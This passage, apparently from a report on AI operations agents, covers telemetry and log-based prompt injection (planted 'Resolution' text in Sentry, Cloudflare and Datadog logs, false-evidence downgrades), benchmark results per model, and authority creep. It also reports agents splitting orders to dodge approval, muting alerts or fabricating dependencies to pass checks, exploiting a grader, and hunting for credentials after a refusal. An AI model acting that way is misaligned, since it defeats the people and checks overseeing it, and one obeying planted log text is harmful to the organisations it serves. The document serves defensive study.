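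A few hours later, health checks began to fail on machines that were healthy but hadn't yet received their network settings. Automation removed these machines from service and put them back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. The connection errors ended after engineers turned the failover off. The event lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

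AWS disabled the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix them, and it is adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover. Both steps are possible because an Enactor can take only a few actions, so engineers can find the faulty sequence and block it. An operations agent is harder to fix this way because nobody can list in advance everything it might do.

An agent can also look for a way around whatever blocks it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical retailer with one agent that keeps products in stock and another that limits the money tied up in inventory. When the second agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. A controller with fixed rules would have kept submitting the large order.

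The same flexibility could help if agents had better information. Li and colleagues propose a layer between agents and the cloud provider that detects conflicting requests and shares each agent's intentions with the other. An agent that learns of a planned replacement can then stop and ask a person, which the delayed Enactor could not do.

### Taking credit for a recovery

Many faults clear on their own. Suppose 60% of the shop's slow-response alerts clear within ten minutes whatever anyone does. An agent that restarts the checkout each time will see a recovery after at least 60% of its restarts, even if restarting does nothing. To tell whether the restarts help, the team needs to know how often the service recovers without them.

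Tian and colleagues compared results in SRE-Marathon with runs without an agent. The fixed runbook made the most repairs but left 11% more traffic degraded by errors or long delays than there was without an agent. OpsMem, a diagnosis agent using GPT-5.6 Luna, repaired no faults, yet its runs had 23% less degraded traffic.

OpsMem's actions may have eased symptoms without removing their causes. Chance may also explain part of the difference, since each figure is an average of runs on only three applications. Either way, anyone judging by traffic alone would have credited OpsMem with repairs it never made.

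A team can't replay a production incident to see what would have happened without the agent. It could estimate the agent's effect by having the agent leave a random share of minor alerts alone for ten minutes, then comparing their recovery rate with that of the alerts the agent handled right away. Some customers would have a slower checkout as a result, so this test makes sense only for faults that do little harm.

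### Clearing the alert without fixing the fault

The shop's alert fires after three crashes within eight hours, and the leaking checkout crashes every three hours. An agent told to clear the alert could raise the threshold to four crashes. The leak would then never trigger the alert, because four crashes three hours apart span nine hours. The agent could also mute the alert or disable the check that detects crashes. Each of these changes would satisfy the instruction, but customers would keep losing orders.

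Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent passes a check without completing the task behind it. According to *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), the agent doesn't need to deceive anyone or intend to evade the check, because it optimises what the check measures. Agents also try things far faster than people do, so they have more chances to find a gap in the check.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports a clear case from a related task, in which agents had to set up software that needed a missing component. Some wrote their own replacement, and the tests passed. An explicit ban made this less common but didn't stop it, and some agents broke a rule they had just quoted. The samples were small, so it is uncertain how much the ban helped.

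The same paper summarises EvilGenie, a benchmark for catching coding agents that game their tests. Agents gamed the tests more often when the task was ambiguous and the tests were defective. A badly tuned alert that fires while the service is healthy creates the same problem, because no repair can clear it and the agent can carry out its instruction only by changing the alert.

Fu and colleagues also looked for gaming in Incident-Arena, using GPT-6 Astra to judge each run. They found that every model attempted it, in ways that ranged from searching for solution files to choosing a temporary recovery over a lasting repair. Their AI judges sometimes disagreed, so the exact rates are unreliable. But in an earlier version of one task, an agent exploited a flaw to run code on the machine that graded it.

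These experiments show that agents will game a check, including in operations tasks, but not how often an agent would mute a real alert in production, where instructions, permissions and checks differ from those in a benchmark.

Some alerts need editing, so simply banning agents from editing them would also block useful changes. *AlertGuardian* (2026) examined more than 200 systems at one company and found about 200,000 alert rules. One system had 59,607 active rules. Many rules duplicated others or used thresholds so low that normal fluctuations triggered them.

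People also silence alerts in ways that hide real problems. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) studies rules that detect attacks on computers. When a rule produces false alarms, its maintainer can rarely remove the harmless activity that triggers it. Making the rule more precise is hard and sometimes impossible, so the maintainer adds an exception. These exceptions accumulate and tend to stay in place. In one case, routine upgrades to Microsoft's Defender security software kept triggering a rule, so the maintainer made it ignore all machine accounts. The rule now also misses an attacker who uses one.

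The Kiro team lets its agent draft changes to thresholds, but Somarouthu says a person must review each one. A useful test is whether the new rule would still have fired during past incidents. The shop's edit, which raised the threshold from three crashes to four, would fail this test because the new rule would not have fired during the incident that prompted the edit.

### Wrong lessons in memory

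Agents that store lessons from past incidents have a slower feedback loop. An error in a stored lesson may do no harm until a similar alert fires weeks later, when nobody connects the error to the original incident.

The Kiro team stores each correction from an engineer and adds it to every future session. Somarouthu reports that when a session ended, the software saved any pending text as a lesson. If a session was interrupted, that text could be a raw ticket comment. Later sessions then treated these comments as operational advice.

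The team now checks the format of each lesson before saving it, and a nightly job removes bad entries. The format check should stop stray comments, but a false lesson in the right format would still pass. Suppose the shop's agent restarts the checkout during a brief network problem, which then ends on its own. The agent could save the lesson "Restart the checkout when responses are slow", and it would pass the check. If later sessions follow it, some of their restarts will also come before a recovery, and the record will appear to confirm the lesson.

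Documentation can spread errors in the same way. One outdated line in a Kiro reference document led to mistakes in several tickets before a person noticed. After each bad session, the team now looks for the document that misled the agent and corrects it. This is better than correcting only the answer, because the agent uses the same document in every later session. Someone still has to notice that the session went badly, which is unlikely if the service happened to recover.

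A team can reduce the risk by recording with each lesson which incident it came from, what the agent changed, and whether anyone confirmed the cause. If the explanation for an incident turns out to be wrong, the team can then remove every lesson that depends on that incident.

### Deciding when two alerts are the same fault

An unresolved fault keeps producing alerts, and each alert can start an agent. LaunchDarkly's chain of agents could have produced five nearly identical fixes from five alerts about one error. To prevent this, Salem gave every failure a key made from its source, service, environment, monitor or pipeline name, and main error message. The key leaves out details that change each time, so two alerts about one fault should have the same key.

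The agents check the key three times. The triage agent looks for an open ticket before creating one. The validator looks again, in case two alerts both passed triage before either had a ticket. The implementation agent then looks for an existing pull request. The delayed Enactor at AWS checked only once, at the start, and the result was out of date by the time it acted.

When a new alert's key matches an earlier ticket, the agents' response depends on what happened to that ticket. If someone is already working on the fault, the agents drop the new alert. If a fix has shipped and the fault is back, they escalate it to a person. If an engineer declined the ticket, they leave it closed.

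When an agent can't finish safely, it moves its ticket to a separate "waiting" column. Salem was tempted to put these tickets with the declined ones. The next alert would then have matched a ticket that a person appeared to have rejected, and the agents would have ignored a fault that nobody had examined.

The Kiro team's agents share a record of the problems they have reported to other teams, so if ten agents see the same incident, only one can report it.

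Salem doesn't say how often LaunchDarkly's key groups alerts wrongly, and no choice of key avoids every mistake. Suppose the shop uses the same method, and an engineer declines a ticket about the discount-code leak because a new version is due the next day. A month later, a different leak crashes the checkout with the same out-of-memory error. The new alert has the same key as the declined ticket, so the agents ignore the new leak. Adding the release number to the key would separate the two leaks, but then any fault that survived a release would get a new ticket after each release.

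## Can text in a log make an agent do harm?

In telemetry injection, an attacker gets text of their choosing into telemetry that an agent will read. Researchers have used this to make agents recommend insecure software, redirect a company's web traffic and run an attacker's program.

### How outsiders write in the logs

Telemetry often records what visitors type, as well as the web address and browser name that come with a request. For example, when a customer enters a discount code that doesn't exist, the shop's checkout service logs an error that includes the code, because an engineer may need it to find the problem. If the customer types a sentence instead of a code, that sentence goes into the log. A failed login can also leave a username there.

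*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that causing errors is the most reliable way for an attacker to get text into a log, since well-designed applications record the input that caused an error. On a test social network, a request for a missing page produced a log entry with the requested address and the page the visitor claimed to have come from. An attacker could write anything in either field without a password or any control over how the application writes its logs.

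Attackers have long put false entries into logs, often to hide what they did. The usual defence is to check that each entry has the right format. Advice planted in an entry doesn't break the format, so it passes that check.

### Commands and false evidence

In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in a language model's input to make it do something other than its assigned task. The attack is indirect if the text arrives in material the model reads, such as a web page or a log. The best-known form is a command to ignore earlier instructions and do something else. The model receives its instructions and the log as one stream of text, so it can mistake text in the log for an instruction.

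False evidence works differently because it doesn't change the agent's task. An attacker might use the discount code field to claim that the current version of the payment software is causing the checkout's errors and to recommend an older version, which has a known security hole. An agent looking for a cause and a fix finds both in the log and recommends the downgrade, and the attacker then uses the hole. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking because the planted text offers the agent a shortcut to completing its task.

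Some false evidence contains no advice. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that chooses software libraries by their recorded success rates. An attacker submits false failure reports for a secure library and false success reports for a malicious one, so the agent starts recommending the malicious one. A filter that searches for suspicious sentences would miss these reports. At the shop, an attacker could send thousands of failing requests just after a release, so that the agent blames the release and rolls it back, removing any security fix it contained.

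### 180 attacks on two agents

Pasquini and colleagues automated the whole attack, assuming an attacker who knows nothing about the agent or its model:

1. A crawler lists the pages and forms that the application offers to the public.
2. A second program sends requests with the planted text in every field it can safely alter. It also requests pages that don't exist. On the social network, 120 requests left 29 telemetry entries containing the text.
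3. The errors trigger an alert, which the researchers set to fire at more than 100 errors in a minute. The alert starts the agent.
4. The agent collects telemetry, reads the planted text and submits a remedy.

The researchers tried this on three applications from the AIOpsLab benchmark: the social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking site. They used two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Flash adds supervision of the agent's steps and lets it learn from past failures. The planted text was an argument for one of three harmful remedies: installing software from an attacker's package source, downgrading a service to a vulnerable version, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials.

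The attack succeeded in about 90% of trials. It worked 96% of the time against GPT-4o and 84% of the time against GPT-4.1. Agent design made little difference (91% for ReAct and 89% for Flash). Flash with GPT-4.1 adopted the attacker's remedy in 37 of 45 trials (82.2%).

The flood of bad requests was the only problem. None of the applications had a fault, so the right response was to report the flood and leave the software alone. Attackers can easily exploit an agent that assumes every alert is caused by a fault.

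The hotel site was the hardest to attack, with a success rate of 82%. Outsiders could write only to its traces, which recorded web addresses, and the encoding used for those addresses garbled the planted text. On the online shop, the agent had so much other telemetry that it sometimes never read the planted entries. Only about one request in eighteen there left a trace of the attack, but the success rate was still 92%.

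The attack doesn't require an alert either. When Flash with GPT-4.1 ran on a schedule and looked for problems on its own, it adopted the attacker's remedy in 11 of 15 runs.

Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten stock injection phrases from public sources, such as demands to ignore all previous instructions. They attached each phrase to a harmful remedy and ran it three times on the combination that had been easiest to attack. None of the attacks succeeded. The agent recognised the text as malicious in 54% of the runs and ignored it in 43%. Many of these phrases were written for chatbots and look out of place in a server log, so a better disguised command might still succeed.

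Two programs that detect prompt injection, Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2, caught none of the false evidence. A third, a research detector called DataSentinel, caught 15%.

### Why a reviewer might believe the agent

The agents often made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the planted text attributed the errors to the web server, and the agent looked up the server's exact version and added it to the diagnosis. An engineer who checks the version will find that it's correct, and may also know that no outsider could have seen it. This makes the whole explanation look like the result of an investigation.

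A trial counted toward the 90% figure if the agent merely recommended the harmful remedy. Where a person must approve the change, the attacker also has to fool that person, and Pasquini and colleagues didn't test whether engineers would approve. A language model judged whether each remedy matched the attacker's. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes.

The attacks in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) target a language model that only advises security analysts, for example by labelling or summarising events. Text planted in a log could lead the model to label an attack as harmless or omit it from a summary, which would give the attacker more time. The harm then comes from analysts not responding to the attack, so there is no proposed change for a person to reject.

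### Do newer models resist?

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026, including several newer ones. This was a related test, not a replication, because Shah placed the text directly in cloud logs, error reports and build output instead of sending requests to an application.

The set contains 32 attacks and 10 harmless records for comparison. Most of the attacks follow the false-evidence pattern and include a command that looks like the official fix for the error. Each model received every record five times under three sets of instructions. The first let the agent investigate and fix problems, the second told it to report its findings without fixing anything, and the third urged it to apply fixes directly. The test software intercepted every command, so none of them ran.

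The table shows how often each model issued the planted command word for word under the first two sets of instructions. The last two columns cover only agents that were free to fix problems and count any dangerous command, whether planted or the model's own.

| Model | Planted command, free to fix | Planted command, told not to fix | Any dangerous command, attack records | Any dangerous command, harmless records |
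|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Newer models did better, but the best of them were less safe than the first column suggests. Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 31 of 160 attack runs and in none of the 50 harmless runs, so the planted text probably influenced it. Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless records as in attack runs, which suggests that it tends to make risky changes in general. Shah identified dangerous commands with simple, unvalidated text patterns, so small differences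 mean little.

Recognising an attack didn't always stop a model from acting on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro once called a record suspicious, removed the web address that would have received stolen data, and then issued the rest of the planted command. GPT-4o resisted one blatant attack in all five runs but obeyed all five times when a disguised attack cited a made-up company procedure.

Detectors again missed almost every attack. Microsoft's flagged one of 32 and Google's flagged none, although both flagged the same text when Shah removed the log formatting around it. Shah reported this to both companies, and Google replied that its reward programme does not cover such bypasses, "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is."

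### Fake error reports in Sentry

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running software. Each customer's key for sending reports is in the public code of the customer's website, so anyone can copy it and send a report of their own.

In June 2026, Tenet Security, a startup that sells protection against rogue agents, built an attack that uses text in an error report. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, the attacker sends Sentry a fake error with a "Resolution" section that looks exactly like Sentry's own advice. A developer later asks a coding agent to fix the open Sentry issues. The agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server and runs the attacker's command with the developer's permissions, which can expose cloud keys and private code.

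Tenet claims an 85% success rate in controlled tests with Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and says it found 2,388 organisations with usable keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* adds that Tenet confirmed the attack against more than 100 real targets. These figures come from a vendor that sells protection against such attacks, but the mechanism is plausible because it requires only a public key and an agent that trusts the reply.

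The agents ran the command even when Tenet had told them to ignore untrusted data. Shah's instruction not to fix anything worked much better for most models, probably because an agent can obey it without working out which parts of a report to trust. But the instruction also stops the agent from making useful repairs.

On 3 June, Tenet told Sentry about the attack. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the cause, calling the problem "technically not defensible". It instead added a filter for one string, which an attacker can get past by changing the wording. Sentry can't distinguish an invented crash from a real one if both arrive with a valid key, but it could show agents which parts of a report came from outside. That would at least make it harder to imitate Sentry's own advice.

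### Blocked requests and borrowed trust

In August 2026, Tenet presented similar attacks on Cloudflare and Datadog at the DEF CON security conference. Cloudflare runs a firewall that blocks malicious web requests. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* explains that the firewall blocked Tenet's request, as it should, and logged it word for word. When someone asked an agent to review the event, the agent followed the instructions in the log and changed the company's DNS records, sending visitors to an address the attacker controlled. The agent then reported the issue as resolved.

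The agent could do this because it had permission to read the firewall's log and change DNS records. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a Cloudflare setup that might be vulnerable to the attack.

The Cloudflare attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the model that never issued a planted command in Shah's test. Shah used a fixed set of attacks, whereas Tenet also describes having one AI session write attacks on another and use each refusal to find wording the target would accept. It's unclear whether the Cloudflare attack came from this process, and "nine out of ten" may mean as few as ten runs. Still, a model that resists every attack on a fixed list may give in to an attacker who keeps trying.

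The Datadog attack resembles the one on Sentry. Datadog collects logs and metrics, and Tenet found more than 2,700 keys belonging to Datadog customers in public web pages. An attacker can use such a key to create a fake alert that leads a coding agent to run a malicious program.

Tenet's second attack on Sentry went through Sentry's own agent, Seer, which read the fake error and repeated the attacker's fix as its own finding. A coding agent then received the fix from Seer and applied it. Someone reading only Seer's summary would see no sign that an outsider wrote part of it. LaunchDarkly's chain could have a similar weakness, because its validator checks the repair plan against the original alert, and planted text might appear in both.

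Tenet says it reported everything, that the companies fixed what they could before the talk, and that they acknowledge they can't close the underlying gap on their side. According to PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, all the August attacks were laboratory tests, and nobody had confirmed one in production. PointGuard AI also sells protection for agents, so it has no obvious reason to understate the danger.

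The same pattern extends to any tool that passes outsiders' text to an agent. Forkast cites a report that it also occurs in Jira and in PagerDuty, which sends alerts to engineers. IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) lists support tickets, fraud alerts and mailboxes for reporting abuse as further examples.

### Flaws that vendors could patch

Some flaws have a narrower cause that the vendor can fix. OpenClaw, an AI assistant that reads its own logs when troubleshooting, logged certain connection details from outsiders without sanitizing them. *OpenClaw Flaw Enables AI Log Poisoning Risk* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the flaw affected versions before 2026.2.13. OpenClaw's developers patched it before Eye Security published the details. In Eye Security's test, the agent noticed the planted text and raised an alarm, so an attack using the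 flaw was not guaranteed to succeed.

Attackers can also use an assistant to leak data. Grafana makes dashboards for telemetry, and the security company Noma found that hidden instructions on a web page could make Grafana's assistant send data to an attacker. According to daily.dev, Grafana patched the part that displays images but disputes how serious the flaw was. Grafana says the attack needed significant action by the user and that the assistant gave a warning, while Noma says the attack took fewer than two steps and there was no visible warning.

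PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes a data leak that occurs when a developer opens a log. An attacker plants text in a source that an AI application reads, which causes the application to produce a malicious answer. When OpenAI's log viewer displays that answer, data is sent to the attacker. A contractor that screens reports for OpenAI closed this report as "Not applicable". After PromptArmor published its article, OpenAI confirmed the flaw and said it was working on a fix.

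Log summaries were an early target. *Read Between The Logs* (Matan, 2025) showed that text an attacker put in a request's browser name could reach Google's Gemini Cloud Assist when an engineer clicked "Explain this log entry". In the demonstration by Tenable, Matan's employer, the summary helped the attacker steal the engineer's login details.

### Replacing outsiders' text with labels

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence called AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text before the agent reads the telemetry. It relies on most telemetry having a regular structure, which lets a program work out in advance which parts an outsider can fill.

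Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield crawls the application and sends it requests, as the attack does, but with a harmless marker in place of the planted text. It then searches all the telemetry for the marker. An outsider can write to any field that contains the marker.

Next, a language model writes a template for each kind of entry it found. The template is a pattern that matches the entry and names its parts, such as the time, the error type and the username. A program checks that the template picks out the marked field, and if it doesn't, the model tries again. Because no outsider's text is present at this stage, an attacker can't influence the templates.

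Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield checks all the telemetry the agent requests. When an entry matches a template, it replaces the outsider's value with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see, for example, that one user caused 300 errors. Engineers can still read the original text.

AIOpsShield produced 84 templates for the social network, 132 for the online shop and 12 for the hotel site. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks, none succeeded.

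The test favoured the defence, however. AIOpsShield finds the vulnerable fields with the same crawler and request program that the attack uses, so it had probably found every field the attack would try. The result shows that replacing the text works in fields the defender knows about, but not how many other fields a more inventive attacker would find. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) repeats the finding that this kind of cleaning blocks the attacks without hurting performance, but it cites the same experiment.

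### What the labels miss

A new release can add log messages that AIOpsShield has no templates for, so a team would have to repeat the setup as the software changes. Some error messages have no regular structure for a template to match. Pasquini and colleagues expect defenders to keep an advantage because they can read the source code and most attackers can't. That advantage is smaller for open-source software, and it helps only teams that do the setup thoroughly.

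The labels can also hide the cause of a real fault. Suppose the shop's checkout crashes on any discount code that contains an apostrophe. The agent would see that DiscountCode#7, DiscountCode#12 and DiscountCode#31 all failed, but not what they have in common. In Palcuie's New Year's Eve example, Claude found the suspected fraud by looking inside the failing requests, and labels might have hidden what it saw there. A label could include some safe facts, such as the length of the text and whether it contains punctuation, which would help with the apostrophe but not with every such fault.

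Pasquini and colleagues checked whether the labels made their agent worse at its job. Flash with GPT-4.1 succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. But the tasks covered only two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and a missing database user, and neither depends on what visitors type. On five of the twelve tasks, the agent failed every time, with or without the labels. The test therefore can't rule out that the labels make the agent worse at handling faults that depend on user input.

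*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) suggests keeping outsiders' text but separating it from fields that the cloud provider fills in. The software would shorten the text, mark where it begins and ends, and tell the model to treat it as data. This preserves more evidence for the agent, but it only works if the model follows the instruction. The agents in Tenet's Sentry tests didn't follow theirs. The paper's prototype applies the separation in only one place.

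Neither method helps much when outsiders write the whole record. In the Sentry attack, the attacker supplied the entire error report, so replacing it would leave the agent with nothing to investigate. A support ticket has the same problem, because the customer's description is the reason for reading it. Labels also don't change the number of errors, so an attacker can still make a healthy release look broken by flooding it with bad requests.

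A second check can follow the model's choice of action. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a security system that cleans the attacker's text and then checks the agent's proposed command against a list of permitted ones. This would stop an agent from installing software from an unknown source. It might not stop a downgrade, which was the most successful of the three remedies in Pasquini and colleagues' trials, at 93%. Many teams would want downgrades on the list, because going back to an earlier version is a normal way to end an incident.

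## How does an agent come to hold more authority than anyone meant to give it?

An attacker who controls an operations agent through a log can do only what the agent can do, but that is often more than its owners realise. They check the agent's own permissions and overlook what other systems do with its output. The difference between the authority they think it has and the authority it actually has tends to grow as people add access for one reason after another. Authority creep is this growth in an agent's authority without anyone deciding to grant the total.

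### Permission and authority

*Paradigm Regained*, a paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro, distinguishes permission from authority. A permission lets a program act on something directly. Authority also includes what the program can cause through other programs. In the paper's example, Alice may read a computer's password file and Bob may not. If Alice may send messages to Bob and sends him copies of the file, Bob has the authority to read it without the permission.

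Working out exactly what Bob can read requires knowing how Alice behaves. An upper limit is easier to find, by assuming that every program does everything it is permitted to do and following the permitted paths from Bob. If no path reaches the password file, he can't read it. A path that does reach it shows only that he might be able to, and knowing more about Alice could rule that out.

Both methods are useful for an operations agent. Nobody can predict everything the agent will do, so it is safest to assume that it might use any permission it has. A deployment pipeline follows fixed rules, so engineers can work out what it will do with the agent's output.

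### The confused deputy

The best-known example of misplaced authority long predates AI agents. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, and they could name a file where the compiler would save debugging information.

A compiler at Tymshare kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the company gave it a licence to write files there. The directory also held the company's billing records. One user gave the compiler the name of the billing file as the place to write debugging information. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

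Hardy explains why simple checks wouldn't have solved this. The compiler couldn't refuse every file in that directory, because some users had legitimate access to files there. A list of sensitive files would have needed updating whenever someone added a new one. The compiler's code had been correct until someone added the licence. The underlying problem was that the compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and no way to state which it was using.

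Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler one for the billing file, and the user didn't have one.

A shared agent, like the compiler, can use its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In a hypothetical example from The Hacker News' *AI Agents Are Becoming Privilege Escalation Paths* (2026), a new employee with little access to customer data asks the marketing team's agent why customers are leaving. The agent uses its own broad access to show him details he couldn't have opened himself. With an operations agent, the request can even come from text in a log.

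### From a log entry to production

Suppose the shop's agent may only read the checkout's logs and open pull requests. Earlier, without an agent in mind, the team set up a rule that automatically merges configuration changes of fewer than ten lines if they pass the tests, and a pipeline that deploys every merged change using administrator rights.

1. The agent reads the logs and decides that the checkout needs more memory.
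2. It opens a pull request that raises the memory limit from 512 to 1,024 MiB.
3. The rule finds one changed line in a configuration file. The tests pass, so it merges the change.
4. The pipeline applies the new limit in production.

The agent has changed production, although neither of its permissions mentions production. It could just as easily have set the limit to 100 MiB, too little for the checkout to start, and every new copy would have crashed.

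Teams often keep the pipeline's instructions in a configuration file in the same repository as the code. If the merge rule covers that file, a two-line edit by the agent could make the pipeline run any command as an administrator, including one that deletes the customer database.

The chain can also begin outside the company, with text that a customer enters as a discount code. A permitted path then runs from the shop's public website to its production servers, and the only obstacle is the agent's judgement, which planted text can defeat.

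| Link the team could cut | What the agent can still do to production | What the team loses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's permission to open pull requests | Nothing, unless someone follows its advice | Fixes that are ready to review |
| Automatic merging of the agent's changes | Only what a reviewer approves | Small fixes without a wait |
| The pipeline's administrator rights | Change checkout settings without review | Deployments that need those rights |

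The best single fix is to stop merging the agent's changes automatically. The agent keeps both of its permissions, and engineers can still merge their own small edits automatically. Narrowing the pipeline's rights also helps because it limits the damage from a bad change that a reviewer misses, but on its own it still lets the agent's changes reach production without review.

The cut works only if the merge rule can identify the agent's pull requests, which it can't do if the agent submits them from an engineer's account. The agent must also be unable to approve its own changes or edit the rule. The scientific computing platform described in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) closes a similar loophole. Its coding agents may edit project files freely, but they must always ask before changing their own configuration, because doing so could change their permissions.

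### Inherited credentials and broad tokens

The easiest way to set up an agent is to run it as the person who starts it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that Anthropic's coding agent connects to outside services under the user's identity and can use websites where the user is logged in. The agent's scheduled jobs run with every connected credential. An agent set up this way can use access that an engineer has collected over years, most of it unrelated to the agent's task.

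Agents often act under identities that aren't their own, according to a survey of 228 IT and security professionals described in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). In 31% of organisations, agents act under a person's identity, and 43% use shared accounts. Only 36% give an agent its own identity. Some do more than one of these. The Cloud Security Alliance ran the survey, but the vendor Aembit paid for it and helped write the questions.

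A token created for one job may also allow many others. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that summarises the open issues in one GitHub repository. The assistant needs two read-only tools, but an older type of GitHub token gives it about 40, 16 of which can make changes, and lets it use them in every repository the user can access.

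A narrower token would prevent this, but it would also stop the assistant from doing the user's next task, such as fixing a failing build. People therefore have a reason to choose the broad token even if they know the risk.

### Credentials the agent finds

An agent can also gain authority by finding a credential. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that was refused access partway through a task. Instead of asking for permission, it searched configuration files and environment variables (settings that a computer passes to its programs) for other tokens. Anthropic attributes such incidents to agents being overeager in pursuing the user's goal.

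An agent has the authority granted by every usable credential in the files it can read. About a quarter of developers put credentials directly into scripts or configuration files, according to a survey reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026). The survey comes from 1Password, which sells software for storing credentials.

Agents also tend to choose more powerful tools than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) finds this across many widely used models, including when a weaker tool fails temporarily. Parkinson and colleagues cite tests of 11 agents on 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *FORTIS* (2026) finds the same tendency when no one is attacking the agent. For example, when a request has several targets, models may choose a tool with access to many resources instead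 of using a narrower one several times.

Excess authority matters most when an agent's task is to grant access. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that an automated check stopped the attempt.

### Access that outlives its purpose

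During an outage, an engineer might give the agent write access to a database so that it can clear a stuck queue. Nobody removes the access after the queue clears, because removing it wouldn't fix anything and might break something.

The figures on leftover access don't separate emergency access from other kinds. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) reports that 42% of IT and security leaders in a survey by Delinea, which sells identity security, had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended.

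Arrakis Security, another vendor, measured leftover access by examining thousands of agents in its customers' production systems. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days but still had working credentials. About a quarter of these could be started from outside the company by a web request they had no way to verify.

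This is stronger evidence than a survey of opinions, but Arrakis' customers may not be typical. Some of the idle agents may also run only once a quarter, though that is a harder explanation to apply to the 44% that had not run for 180 days.

### New tools and new paths

Teams often assess a new tool on its own, although the risk may come from combining it with something else. Suppose the shop stops merging its agent's changes automatically, then gives the agent a seemingly harmless tool for posting in the team's chat. A deployment bot accepts commands from the same chat, so the agent now has another path to production, without a pull request.

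Passing work to another agent can have the same effect. Arrakis found agents that could hand a task to a second agent with its own credentials and receive the results without ever having the second agent's permissions. Immuta's security chief argues in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026) that this makes the problem different from employees collecting permissions. An agent may serve several people with different access, and may create other agents that nobody considered when approving the first.

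Agents can also load skills, which are packaged instructions and programs for one kind of task. *SkillScope* (2026) looked for third-party skills that do more than their task requires. Its category counts imply about 6,600 confirmed cases. The extra behavior came mainly from the written instructions, so a review of only the program code would miss much of it.

### Approvals relax with experience

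Removing an approval gate gives an agent more authority even if its credentials stay the same. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests they have changed how they supervise it, watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be reasonable for someone editing code at a desk, but it doesn't help when an alert starts an agent while everyone is asleep. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, so the figures don't show exactly how much any one person changed.

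Anthropic's August data suggests that many of the remaining approvals are a formality. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the high rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

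The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than an engineer working on production. Anthropic was also promoting its own automated check, which caught 89% of the commands, but that doesn't explain why the testers got worse as the prompts accumulated.

People also write standing rules that skip the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command, while another 43% have rules such as one allowing every Python program. A Python program can delete files, send data and start other programs, so a rule like that gives the agent authority to do almost everything the user can do.

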